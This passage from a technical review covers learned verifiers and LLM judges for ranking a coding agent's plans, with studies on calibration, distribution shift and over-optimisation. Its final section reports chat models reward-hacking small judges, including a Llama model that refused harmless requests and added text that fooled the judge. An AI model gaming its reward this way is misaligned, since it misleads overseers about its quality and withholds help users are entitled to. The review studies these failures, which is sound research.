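The reasoned verdict scored higher every time, but the margin ranged from 0.2 to 8.0 points. Huang and colleagues report the better of two training methods for Think-J, which gives Think-J a slight advantage. Most of the 8-point gap comes from reasoning questions, where the scalar model scored 61.4% and Think-J 80.4%.

None of these small judges reached GPT-4o's 86.7%. A 32-billion-parameter version scored 90.5% after training on 9,832 samples, but its starting model already scored 86.5%, so the labels added four points.

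Reasoning seems to help most when the labels are poor. Huang and colleagues divided HH-RLHF into four groups by label quality, as estimated by a reward model. The scalar model matched or beat Think-J on the two groups with better labels. On the other two, it dropped sharply, even below chance, while Think-J stayed fairly stable. The below-chance result suggests that many of those labels were systematically wrong, and more of them would have made the scalar model worse.

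It is unclear how far that robustness extends. According to *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026), a wrong label in this kind of training misleads a model only if it sometimes produces that wrong answer itself. This protects a model solving open-ended problems, but a judge choosing between two plans can easily produce either verdict. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that resistance to wrong labels also varies by model, and that a Llama model fit corrupted mathematics labels nearly as fast as clean ones.

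J4R adds a way to reduce position bias. The judge writes 16 analyses with each pair in one order and 16 with it reversed. Training compares each analysis with the average of all 32 and with the average for its own order, so the judge is rewarded most for being right in both. It gave the same verdict in both orders on 81.14% of JudgeBench pairs, up from 68.86%. The table compares J4R with larger prompted judges on three sets of reasoning questions. A verdict must be right in both orders to count, so guessing scores 25%.

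| Judge | PPE | JudgeBench | ReasoningJudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompassJudger-7B, J4R's starting model | 44.02 | 49.14 | 37.76 | 43.64 |
| J4R, 7B | 49.14 | 56.86 | 45.04 | 50.35 |
| GPT-4o | 50.86 | 50.29 | 45.25 | 48.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.89 | 74.86 | 58.53 | 68.43 |
| OpenAI o1 | 72.90 | 83.71 | 73.10 | 76.57 |

Xu and colleagues report an average of 47.18 for GPT-4o, but its scores on the three benchmarks average 48.80, which halves J4R's lead. That lead comes entirely from JudgeBench, since GPT-4o is slightly ahead on the other two benchmarks. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 score far higher than both. They can often solve the question and check the answers against their own solution, and training on 10,000 labels didn't give a 7-billion-parameter model that ability. A small judge may also struggle to judge a repair plan if it couldn't write a working repair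 itself.

Taking a majority vote over 30 verdicts narrows the gap somewhat, raising J4R's JudgeBench accuracy to 64.94%, still well below o1's. Each verdict takes about 270 tokens, so comparing the four repair plans in both orders, which needs 12 verdicts, would take more than 3,000 tokens, whereas a scalar reward model generates no text.

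## Whether the scores can be read as probabilities

A verifier only has to rank plans correctly if a developer just wants the best of four. If the developer also wants to know whether that plan is safe to run unsupervised, the verifier needs to be well calibrated too. This means that among all the comparisons where it gives its pick an 80% chance of being better, about 80% of the picks are better. Good ranking doesn't guarantee good calibration. For example, dividing every score by ten leaves the order of the plans unchanged but moves every probability towards 50%.

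### Two measures on ten comparisons

Suppose a reward model compares ten pairs of repair plans, and tests later show which plan in each pair was better. The model's confidence in each pick is σ of the gap between the two plans' scores, so gaps of 3.0, 1.4 and 0.4 give 95%, 80% and 60%.

| Score gap | Confidence | Comparisons | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Sum of squared errors |
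|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.95 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.91 |
| 1.4 | 0.80 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.88 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups comparisons with similar confidence and averages the differences between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,|\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b| = 0.4(0.20) + 0.3(0.13) + 0.3(0.27) = 0.20.$$

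The model is overconfident by 20 points on average. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right pick and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2 = \frac{0.91 + 0.72 + 0.88}{10} = 0.251.$$

A right pick at 95% adds 0.0025 to the sum, while a wrong one adds 0.9025. The model was right six times out of ten, but its Brier score is slightly worse than the 0.25 it would get by giving 50% every time.

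ECE can mislead when used alone. If 60% of picks are correct, a model that assigns 60% confidence to every pick has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.24, but its confidence doesn't show which picks are more likely to be correct. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) therefore reports ECE but compares methods by Brier score and log loss. Brier scores from different papers aren't always comparable. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, which doubles the score when there are two.

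### Why trained scores become too confident

The Bradley–Terry loss for a pair is −log σ(gap), where the gap is the right plan's score minus the wrong plan's. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so once a model orders every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores lowers the loss further. A model with billions of weights can reach that point on a few thousand pairs. Further passes through the data (epochs) then mostly widen the gaps.

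The wide gaps do harm on new pairs. Suppose the model is right on 70% of them and every gap is 3. The average loss is 0.7 × 0.049 + 0.3 × 3.049 = 0.95, worse than the 0.69 from guessing. If every gap were 0.85, which means 70% confidence, the loss would be 0.61 with the same picks. A developer who tracks only accuracy would miss the difference, so it helps to watch the loss on held-out pairs and stop training when it starts to rise. However, Gao and colleagues' experiments showed that repeated passes aren't always harmful.

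Small trained models can also be underconfident. Nandakishore (2026), in *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor*, measured a model with 421 million parameters whose confidence was 21 points too low on average. Li and colleagues found a related Laya model overconfident on pairs in which the worse answer was more elaborate. Of the 267 verdicts it gave with at least 90% confidence, 241 were wrong. Developers therefore have to measure whether a model is overconfident or underconfident on their own task.

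A different mistake is to apply σ to a single score instead of the gap between two scores. When Agnihotri and Kapoor did this with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-V2 reward model, the resulting probabilities that answers were correct averaged 90%, but only 47% of the answers were correct. A single Bradley–Terry score has no absolute meaning, so this mismatch isn't really overconfidence.

### Temperature scaling

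The usual repair divides every gap by one number, the temperature $T$:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{s_i - s_j}{T}\right).$$

The developer picks the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on labelled pairs the model did not train on. A value above 1 makes the model less confident, and a value below 1 makes it more confident. For the ten comparisons above, the best value is about 2.8. The three levels of confidence fall from 95%, 80% and 60% to 74%, 62% and 54%. ECE drops from 0.20 to 0.08 and the Brier score from 0.251 to 0.221. (A real test would use fresh pairs.)

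This keeps the order of the scores, so the same plans are picked. Platt scaling, a common alternative, also adds a constant *b*, giving σ(*a* × score + *b*). When comparing two plans, *b* should normally be zero, because swapping the plans should turn a 70% chance into a 30% chance.

Temperature scaling fits only one parameter, so it needs few labels, but they should come from the task being judged. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, asked eight small judges how likely an answer was to be correct on eight kinds of task. The average Brier score was 0.414. A temperature fitted on a different task lowered it to 0.267, and one fitted on 16 labels from the same task lowered it to 0.243. That is a large improvement, but it is barely better than the 0.25 a judge would get by answering 50% every time. Temperature scaling can reduce a judge's overconfidence, but it can't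 improve the judge's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

A stronger judge gains less from a correction fitted on other tasks. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0.232. Platt scaling made that worse by 0.052 when fitted on other tasks, but improved it by 0.052 when fitted on 16 labels from the target task.

Adjusting a judge's probabilities can make them worse, even with local labels, if the judge is already fairly well calibrated. Li and colleagues fitted temperatures for JEV, a commercial judge that returns a probability for each answer and writes no text, using 64 pairs from RewardBench and 32 from JudgeBench. Log loss on new pairs rose on both benchmarks. The best temperature was 0.65 for RewardBench and 2.15 for JudgeBench, so no single value would have suited both. A developer can keep some labels aside to check whether the adjustment helps.

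### Where a frozen judge's confidence comes from

A prompted judge can include a confidence score in its answer. A program can also get a score from the probabilities of the answer tokens, or by running the judge several times and counting how often it gives the same verdict.

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that judges' confidence significantly overstated how often they were right. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) compared stated confidence with agreement across ten runs. It tested three ordinary models and J1, fine-tuned versions of the same models that had learned to reason before giving a verdict. The table shows expected calibration error (ECE), where lower is better.

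| Judge | JudgeBench, stated | JudgeBench, agreement | RewardBench, stated | RewardBench, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, prompted | 0.188 | 0.171 | 0.038 | 0.059 |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned | 0.263 | 0.259 | 0.007 | 0.075 |
| Qwen 32B, prompted | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.027 | 0.035 |
| Qwen 32B, fine-tuned | 0.113 | 0.105 | 0.043 | 0.249 |
| Llama 70B, prompted | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.045 | 0.041 |
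| Llama 70B, fine-tuned | 0.155 | 0.182 | 0.078 | 0.031 |

Stated confidence looks much better calibrated on RewardBench, but mainly because the questions are easier. A judge that states 95% confidence in every answer is well calibrated on a test where it is right 95% of the time. Ranking repair plans from one agent is likely to be closer in difficulty to JudgeBench.

Agreement takes ten times as much compute and isn't reliably better. It made the Llama judges overconfident, probably because they repeat their mistakes, and it could make the Qwen judges underconfident. Fine-tuning had no consistent effect on calibration. On JudgeBench, a probe on the judge's activations had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than either method for all six judges. On RewardBench, the probe had a higher ECE than both methods for every judge except the fine-tuned Qwen, for which its ECE was lower than agreement's.

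The newest judges state their confidence far more accurately. Li and colleagues found that when GPT-6 Astra gave a verdict at least 90% confidence, it was wrong only 3.5% of the time on RewardBench and 2.0% on JudgeBench. They also tested how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones by measuring how often a random right verdict has higher confidence than a random wrong one. On JudgeBench, where guessing would give 50%, GPT-4.1 mini scored 54%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 63% and GPT-6 Astra 91%.

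Good calibration on one kind of question doesn't guarantee it on another. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 whether general answers contained false claims, without giving it evidence to check them against, its average confidence was 96%, but it agreed with the human labels 56% of the time. A judge that reads only a fault report and four short plans may be in a similar position, since much of what decides the outcome is in code it hasn't seen.

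Token probabilities give finer distinctions than a stated number, but they aren't automatically calibrated. Agnihotri and Kapoor read them from Qwen3.8-27B, which judged answers without writing out its reasoning. Before correction, its expected calibration error ranged from 0.094 on academic questions to 0.211 on code. Platt scaling fitted on mathematics answers increased the error in all four other subjects. When a judge reasons before it answers, token probabilities can be nearly useless for detecting wrong verdicts. Radharapu and colleagues tested a measure based on the highest token probability on JudgeBench, and it scored 44% to 64% at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, depending on the judge.

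Swapping the order of the two plans is a test that takes fewer runs than ten repeats. In Li and colleagues' data, when Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed a verdict after a swap, its original verdict had at least 90% confidence 52% of the time. Averaging the two orders raised its score for separating right and wrong verdicts from 82% to 91%. Averaging made almost no difference to that score for JEV, which rarely reversed a confident verdict.

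### Reward models and prompted judges compared

Very few studies compare the calibration error of a trained reward model with that of a prompted judge. Agnihotri and Kapoor do so most directly, comparing the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-V2 with token probabilities from Qwen3.8-27B. They calibrated both on the same 100 labels. Each verifier scored one answer at a time as correct or incorrect in the first row, and chose the best answer in the other rows.

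| Test | ECE, prompted judge | ECE, reward model | Brier, prompted judge | Brier, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answers (PPE) | 0.059 | 0.073 | 0.222 | 0.217 |
| JudgeBench | 0.067 | 0.063 | 0.373 | 0.352 |
| RM-Bench | 0.036 | 0.022 | 0.219 | 0.079 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.033 | 0.030 | 0.215 | 0.153 |

With 100 labels, the reward model and the judge have nearly the same ECE. The reward model has the better Brier score on every test, but mostly because it is more accurate. On RM-Bench, for example, it was right 95.1% of the time and the judge 84.8%. So the comparison gives little reason to prefer either kind of verifier for its calibration.

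The study also doesn't settle the question for a developer with a few thousand labels, because Skywork-V2 trained on 26 million pairs. A judge that reasons before scoring would probably have done better than the one tested. The company behind the study sells neither model, but it built a third verifier that the study presents as the best, so it had little incentive to get the most out of the other two. Li and colleagues also tested a Skywork reward model but left its scores out of their probability measures. No comparison of this kind appears to exist for agents' plans.

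A developer can also combine a small reward model with a large judge. Li (2026) proves in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* that with ideal calibration, adding another verifier's verdicts can't increase the expected loss. A verifier that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, because the program that combines the verdicts can learn to reverse them. The measured benefits are harder to trust, because the log loss of 0.016 on JudgeBench means giving the right answer a typical probability of about 98%, while GPT-6 Astra is right on 93% of the same 350 pairs.

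### Correcting a noisy judge's totals

Sometimes the developer needs an overall rate, such as the share of an agent's plans that would work, instead of a verdict on each plan. A judge can review thousands of plans, but its errors don't cancel out if it is generally too lenient. The developer can correct the estimated rate with a small labelled sample.

Suppose a judge approves 62% of 1,800 plans. The developer also runs 200 other plans, chosen at random from the same source. The judge approves 124 of those, but only 96 work. Its approval rate overstates the success rate by 28 out of 200, or 14 points, so the corrected estimate of the success rate for the 1,800 plans is 62 − 14 = 48%. This method is called prediction-powered inference. A refined version gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they correlate weakly with the true outcomes.

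*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested such corrections on votes from Chatbot Arena. For three pairs of chatbots with 414 to 494 votes each, it estimated how often people preferred the first chatbot. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged every answer pair, and a random 10% of the votes, about 41 to 49 per chatbot pair, served as labels. The study repeated this 1,000 times with different samples and checked how often a 90% interval contained the true rate.

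Without correction, some of the intervals never contained the true value. The refined method's intervals contained it about 90% of the time and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. An older method, which estimates the judge's error rates and uses them to infer the true value, gave intervals 0.76 to 0.96 wide. It divides by a number that approaches zero as the judge's accuracy approaches chance. For GPT-5.2 on one pair of chatbots, that number was 0.14, which magnifies sampling error about sevenfold.

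The correction made the estimates trustworthy, but the judges added little information. By the standard formula, 41 to 49 human votes alone would give an interval 0.23 to 0.26 wide, no wider than the refined method's. Better judges and more labels help. With 200 labels among 2,000 plans, half of which work, and a judge that is right 80% of the time, Chen and colleagues' formula gives an interval 18% narrower than the labels alone would, about as narrow as 296 labels would give without a judge.

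More verdicts from the judge can't replace the labels. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) shows that treating judges of different quality as equal when pooling them makes rankings "more confidently wrong" as data accumulate, because the intervals shrink around a biased answer. The paper's remedy is to multiply the Bradley–Terry score gap by a separate number for each judge, which works like an inverse temperature.

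### When to ask a person, and when to run nothing

A ranking is enough to choose the highest-scoring plan, but deciding whether to run it requires the probability that it will work, which a Bradley–Terry model doesn't provide. Plan A can have a 95% chance of beating Plan B even when both are likely to fail. To estimate the probability of success, the developer needs to label whether plans that the agent carried out worked, and can then fit Platt scaling to the scores and labels. The constant matters here because it determines which score corresponds to even odds. The labels should come from plans that the verifier selected, since the highest of four scores is more likely than an average one to be too high.

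The thresholds then follow from the costs. Suppose a working repair saves the maintainer one hour, a bad one takes four hours to undo, and a review that reliably catches bad plans takes 24 minutes, or 0.4 hours. If $p$ is the probability that the plan works, the expected gains in hours are

$$\text{run: } p - 4(1-p), \qquad \text{review: } p - 0.4, \qquad \text{discard: } 0.$$

The agent should run a plan without review if $p$, the probability that the plan works, is above 90%, have it reviewed if $p$ is between 40% and 90%, and run nothing if $p$ is below 40%. Poor calibration therefore leads to bad decisions. If the verifier gives 95% to plans that work 75% of the time, the agent runs them unreviewed and loses 0.25 hours on average, while reviewing them would have gained 0.35 hours.

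For choices between two plans, Li describes a way to abstain that doesn't require the developer to specify costs. On labelled pairs, the developer finds a cutoff, say 30%, that the right plan's probability reaches at least 90% of the time. For a new pair, the program keeps every plan at or above the cutoff. If the probabilities are 75% and 25%, it keeps only the first plan. If they are 60% and 40%, it keeps both, and a person decides. As long as new pairs resemble the labelled ones, the program keeps the right plan at least 90% of the time on average.

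A developer can also set a threshold directly from labels, without calibrating first. Li and colleagues accepted JEV's verdict when its confidence was high and otherwise passed the pair to GPT-6 Astra, though a person could play the same role. For each labelled pair, let $d$ be 1 if this arrangement was right and GPT-6 Astra alone was wrong, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 otherwise. They chose the lowest threshold for which

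$$\bar d - 1.645\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}} \ge -0.02,$$

where $\bar d$ is the average, $s_d$ the standard deviation and $n$ the number of labels. This allows for bad luck in a small sample. In simulations, a rule that used the average alone lost more than two points of accuracy in 40% to 50% of cases. With 96 labels, the cautious rule did so in about 5%.

In a live test on 570 new pairs, with 100 labels for each of two workloads, the cautious rule set thresholds of 95% and 99% and matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on both workloads. But a safe threshold passes on most pairs when the first verifier is weak. Here, 74% still went to GPT-6 Astra, so the rule saved only a quarter of the cost.

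The gap between a reward model's scores can serve as its confidence, but it proved less dependable. Li and colleagues accepted Skywork-V2's choice when the gap was at least 4, a threshold they chose by the simpler rule. Compared with GPT-6 Astra alone, this gained 2.8 points on RewardBench and lost 6.7 on JudgeBench. With JEV first, the same rule gained 1.3 points on RewardBench and lost 0.7 on JudgeBench.

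Recalibrating a verifier after setting its threshold can also make decisions worse. Afrin and Shihab kept a threshold of 50% and applied Platt scaling fitted on other tasks. The share of answers above the threshold fell from 74% to 37%, and the average decision loss rose from 0.507 to 0.728. After any change to the scores, the threshold needs to be rechecked on labels from the task.

Labels can't help a verifier detect faults that its method of checking doesn't reveal. Agnihotri and Kapoor's verifier, which read code without running it, scored 487 programs above 90%, but only 74% of them were correct. Refitting on 100 labelled programs cut its expected calibration error (ECE) on code from 0.142 to 0.090, but didn't help it tell faulty programs from correct ones.

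## New tasks, new agents and optimisation pressure

Developers usually test a verifier on the same kinds of tasks and agents that supplied its training labels. In use, both can change. The maintainer of the export tool may move on to payment faults, or replace the coding agent's model with a newer one. Researchers call this change distribution shift. The main objection to small trained verifiers is that they learn the quirks of their training set and fail on work that looks different. Kwok and colleagues share this objection.

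### Four fine-tuned judges against GPT-4

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) provided early evidence for this objection in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*. They took four open judges with 7 or 13 billion parameters, each of which had roughly matched GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 on its own developers' tests, and ran each on the others' tests. The table shows accuracy in percent for three of the judges. The last column gives the range over LLMBar's four adversarial sets, in which the worse answer looks better.

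| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Multi-turn chats | Adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM, 7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 48.7 | 23 to 47 |
| PandaLM, 7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 55.2 | 17 to 43 |
| Auto-J, 13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 51.7 | 21 to 47 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 66.9 | 64 to 77 |

On its own test, which GPT-4 had labelled, JudgeLM came within two points of GPT-4, but it trailed GPT-4 by 18 points on multi-turn chats. All three fine-tuned judges did worse than guessing on the adversarial pairs, so they had learned to prefer polished answers.

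The fourth judge, Prometheus, was trained to grade one answer at a time. On its own test, its grades correlated at 0.86 with the reference grades, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4. But when choosing between two answers on JudgeLM's test, it was right only 25% of the time. Grading the two answers separately and comparing the grades raised this to 54%.

Fine-tuning also left the judges hard to redirect. When Huang and colleagues changed Auto-J's prompt to ask specifically about factual errors, its accuracy on three sets of such errors fell by 0.4 to 1.4 points. In the export repair, adding "the project no longer accepts new libraries" to a trained verifier's prompt might therefore not lower Plan D's score. A frozen judge would probably follow the new rule.

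To explain these results, the team trained three judges on JudgeLM's data: a 7-billion-parameter model that wrote its verdict, the same model with a classification head, and a classifier about 20 times smaller. All three scored 81% to 82% on JudgeLM's test, and they agreed with one another much more than with GPT-4. The training labels had evidently shaped the judges' verdicts more than model size or general knowledge. Huang and colleagues concluded that a fine-tuned judge becomes a "task-specific classifier".

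These judges date from 2023, and some of their failures came from using them in a format they weren't trained on. A developer who only ranks plans can avoid that problem. Auto-J, which was trained on both formats, even beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test. More importantly, the comparison leaves out the base models that the judges were fine-tuned from, so it shows that GPT-4 was better on unfamiliar tasks but not that fine-tuning made the small models worse.

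### Trained verifiers on unfamiliar tasks

Several newer studies include the untrained model, and their results depend a good deal on how the verifier was trained. In *ToolPRMBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a 4-billion-parameter model to choose the better of two tool calls. The first learned to output the choice, the second also learned to imitate GPT-5-mini's reasoning, and the third used reinforcement learning with a reward for correct choices. All three improved on examples like those in training. On examples outside the training distribution, the first two versions' performance fell by a relative 20.4% and 13.6%, while the third still improved.

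*VerifyMAS* (2026) reports a similar split for models that trace the cause of a failure in a team of agents. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model to name the cause directly made it worse on a benchmark from another source, while fine-tuning to check possible explanations improved results on that benchmark. A model that outputs an answer directly can rely on any feature that predicts the training labels, whereas checking an explanation may force it to use more of the evidence. Neither study tests a scalar reward model, but such a model also outputs its answer directly, so it may also generalise poorly.

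Ordinary fine-tuning sometimes works, though. *TrajAD* (2026) describes a verifier trained to find errors in trajectories from mathematics, reasoning, coding and web tasks. On tasks in simulated physical environments, which were not in its training data, its F1 score was 83.1%, compared with 70.9% without training. A stricter exact-match score rose from 11.5% to 38.3%. A version also trained on the physical tasks did better still, so the skill carried over only partly. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026) likewise found that a 3-billion-parameter verifier helped agents in simulated environments only after fine-tuning. On one benchmark, the success rate was 49% with the trained verifier and 44% with the same model untrained.

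The most encouraging case for coding agents comes from *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026), which trained a critic mainly on records of people working with agents rather than on benchmark runs. When the critic chose among eight attempts on SWE-bench, it beat random choice by 15.9 points on the subset where reranking could make a difference. Scout's modest gain on bioinformatics tasks is also consistent with partial transfer.

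Results in robotics are mixed on whether trained verifiers generalise to new tasks. *DiVeR* (2026) reports that a verifier trained on one kind of task, such as opening and closing things, also helped with others, such as picking up objects. But in *EVE* (2025), a group of vision-language models with no additional training outperformed two trained verifiers, one trained on 175,000 demonstrations and the other on 20 million synthetic preferences. So a very large training set doesn't guarantee that a verifier will generalise.

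How closely the new task resembles the old one probably matters more. Reward models for mathematics and web navigation did poorly on ToolPRMBench's tool calls, and many struggled to exceed 55% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. A verifier trained on export repairs is more likely to work on payment repairs than on bioinformatics, but only a test on payment repairs can show whether it does.

### When the agent's model changes

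A new agent model can make plans harder to judge even if the tasks stay the same. It may write longer plans, make different mistakes, or make the old mistakes less obvious. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on mathematics problems. They divided answer-writing models into an older group, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and a newer group, which solved 42% to 50%. Each test pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model, so a judge could not pick the correct answer by favouring the better model's style.

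They trained three judges on 70,000 pairs from the older group, then fresh copies on 70,000 pairs from the newer group. The judges learned to imitate GPT-4o's correct written judgements and to prefer them to its incorrect ones. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each judge got right in both presentation orders, so guessing scores 25%. All the problems are new to the judges, except in the last column.

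| Judge | Untrained, new answers | Trained on old answers, tested on old | Trained on old answers, tested on new | Retrained on new answers, tested on new | Retrained, new answers to training problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 27.8 | 58.5 | 55.3 | 59.3 | 65.2 |
| Ministral, 8B | 29.1 | 56.7 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 67.3 |
| Mistral, 24B | 38.0 | 71.4 | 65.2 | 71.1 | 81.3 |

Every judge trained on old answers did worse on new ones, by 3.2 to 6.2 points. The untrained models also lost 2.7 to 4.7 points, so the new answers seem to be harder to judge. Retraining improved results by 4.0 to 7.6 points, which is a better measure of how far the labels had gone out of date.

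After the agent changed, the outdated judges were still far better than untrained ones, keeping 76% to 87% of the improvement that fresh training gave. On general-knowledge questions, where the training sets had only 10,000 pairs, retraining added 3.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter judge and 4.4 for the 24-billion-parameter one.

The retrained judges had at least as much trouble with new problems as with new answer-writers. They scored 5.9 to 10.2 points lower on unfamiliar problems than on new answers to their training problems. Every fault report is an unfamiliar problem, so a developer who tests on repairs from the training set will overestimate the verifier's performance.

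Some verifiers have also worked with several agents. SWE-Verifier's gain carried over to a second coding agent, and *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) reports good results from using one small critic to guide six coding agents without retraining. But Pan and colleagues' verifier barely helped when all its training runs came from models other than the agent it was used with.

### How often to relabel

A developer can respond to these losses by collecting new labels whenever the agent changes. How often this is necessary depends on how large a lead the trained verifier has over a frozen judge. If the lead is $m$ points when the labels are fresh, and each new agent model costs the verifier $\ell$ points compared with retraining, the lead lasts for about

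$$\frac{m}{\ell}$$

upgrades. Singh and colleagues' mathematics results suggest 4 to 8 points for $\ell$. With a lead of 5 points, one upgrade uses up most or all of it. With a lead of 15 points, the verifier stays ahead for about two to four upgrades.

A team that changes its agent's model every four months would need new labels about three times a year if the verifier's lead is small, and about once a year if the lead is large. This is a rough estimate. The old and new model families in the experiment came out about three to nine months apart, and some of the newer models were also much larger. Requiring a correct verdict in both orders probably makes the losses look bigger than ordinary pairwise accuracy would. Singh and colleagues also didn't test whether the losses add up over several upgrades.

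How much human work relabelling takes depends on where the labels come from. If a reviewer needs three minutes per pair, 2,000 pairs take 100 hours, and three rounds a year take 300. A company could manage that, but a lone maintainer could not. If tests supply the labels, the agent could carry out four plans for each of 500 past repairs. If one of the four plans works for each repair, those 2,000 runs would give 1,500 labelled pairs with very little human work, although the three pairs from each repair would share the same working plan.

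A smaller check can show whether a full round is needed. At 75% accuracy, 300 independent pairs give a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, which is enough to detect a drop of about five points. Running the frozen judge on the same pairs would show whether the trained verifier is still ahead. The frozen judge needs this check too, since a new agent's plans may be harder for it to rank. Probes and attribute weights can also go out of date, but refitting them takes fewer labels than retraining a model.

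Training a new verifier from the original model is safer than briefly training the old one on new pairs, and with a few thousand pairs it is also quick. Singh and colleagues say the brief extra training nearly matched full retraining for two of their three judges, but their detailed scores don't support that. On new answers to unfamiliar problems, the extra training recovered about half of the possible gain for Llama, about a sixth for the 24-billion-parameter Mistral and none for Ministral.

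### Choosing a plan and training an agent

Using a verifier to choose among four repair plans does not change the agent. If one plan in 1,000 happens to contain wording that earns an undeserved high score, the chance that at least one of the four contains it is only 0.4%, so this weakness will rarely affect the choice.

Training the agent on the verifier's scores is much riskier than using them only to rank plans. Whenever the agent writes a plan that the verifier overrates, it gets a high reward and becomes more likely to write another. If each update doubled the odds, the share of these plans would grow from 0.1% to about 50% in ten updates. Gao and colleagues measured this kind of over-optimisation.

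A team can go from selecting plans to training the agent without noticing. If it fine-tunes the agent on the highest-scoring plans, or keeps revising the agent's prompt to raise the average score, the verifier's errors will start to influence the plans the agent produces.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains over-optimisation as a distribution shift. The reward model learned from the original model's answers, but training produces answers that look less and less like them. The paper's remedy is to retrain the reward model regularly on the existing labels, with more weight on the pairs that the current model would be likely to write. If the agent wrote Plans A and C independently, the standard weight for that pair is

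$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(A)} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(C)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(C)},$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the old or new version of the agent writes the plan. If the new version is three times as likely to write Plan A and half as likely to write Plan C, the pair counts 1.5 times. Retraining in this way improved results on summaries and chat without new labels. But it requires the original model's probabilities, and reweighting can't make up for a kind of plan that the original agent never wrote.

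### Judges as training rewards

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when chat models train against small judges. The gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, which scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. The team trained Qwen3 judges on those scores. Some judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, gave only a score, much like a scalar reward model. Others, with 1.7 to 8 billion, reasoned before scoring. Most of the reasoning judges first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, then learned to predict its scores through reinforcement learning.

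The team then used the judges' scores as rewards to train three chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps, and had gpt-oss-120b score their answers to 1,000 new prompts. The table shows each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b before this training, where 100 is perfect, and how the chat models' gold-standard scores changed.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold-standard score during training |
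|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
| 14B, score only, with gpt-oss-120b's rubrics | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Rises, then falls |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation first | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation first | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

The chat models learned to exploit the score-only judges of every size. By the end of training, most of them earned almost the maximum reward from the judge they were trained against, but their gold-standard scores had collapsed. Larger judges only delayed the collapse, and a penalty for moving too far from the original chat model didn't prevent it either. A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b before training did not predict the collapse, since the 14-billion-parameter score-only judge agreed with it more often than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did.

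Reasoning alone did not prevent exploitation. Judges that had never imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning were exploitable in the same way, and so was the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, though less severely. Exploitation was worse with judges that wrote about 40 tokens before scoring than with those that wrote about 200.

The high gold-standard scores of chat models trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges are weaker evidence for small trained verifiers than they first appear. The scores rose slowly at first and then shot up after about 700 to 1,000 steps, so Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from a Llama model trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge. The model consistently refused harmless requests and added text that misled the judge into treating the refusal as correct. gpt-oss-120b gave these answers high scores, even after Liu and colleagues added warnings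 about the trick to its prompt.

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama model's creative writing to a baseline model's about 90% of the time, which put the Llama model ahead of Gemini 2.5. Another Llama model, trained against an 8-billion-parameter judge that compared answers in pairs, used related tricks and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult prompts, compared with 92.4% and 86.8% for OpenAI's o3. Chat models that started from Qwen scored lower on this benchmark, so the exploit doesn't work equally well for every model.

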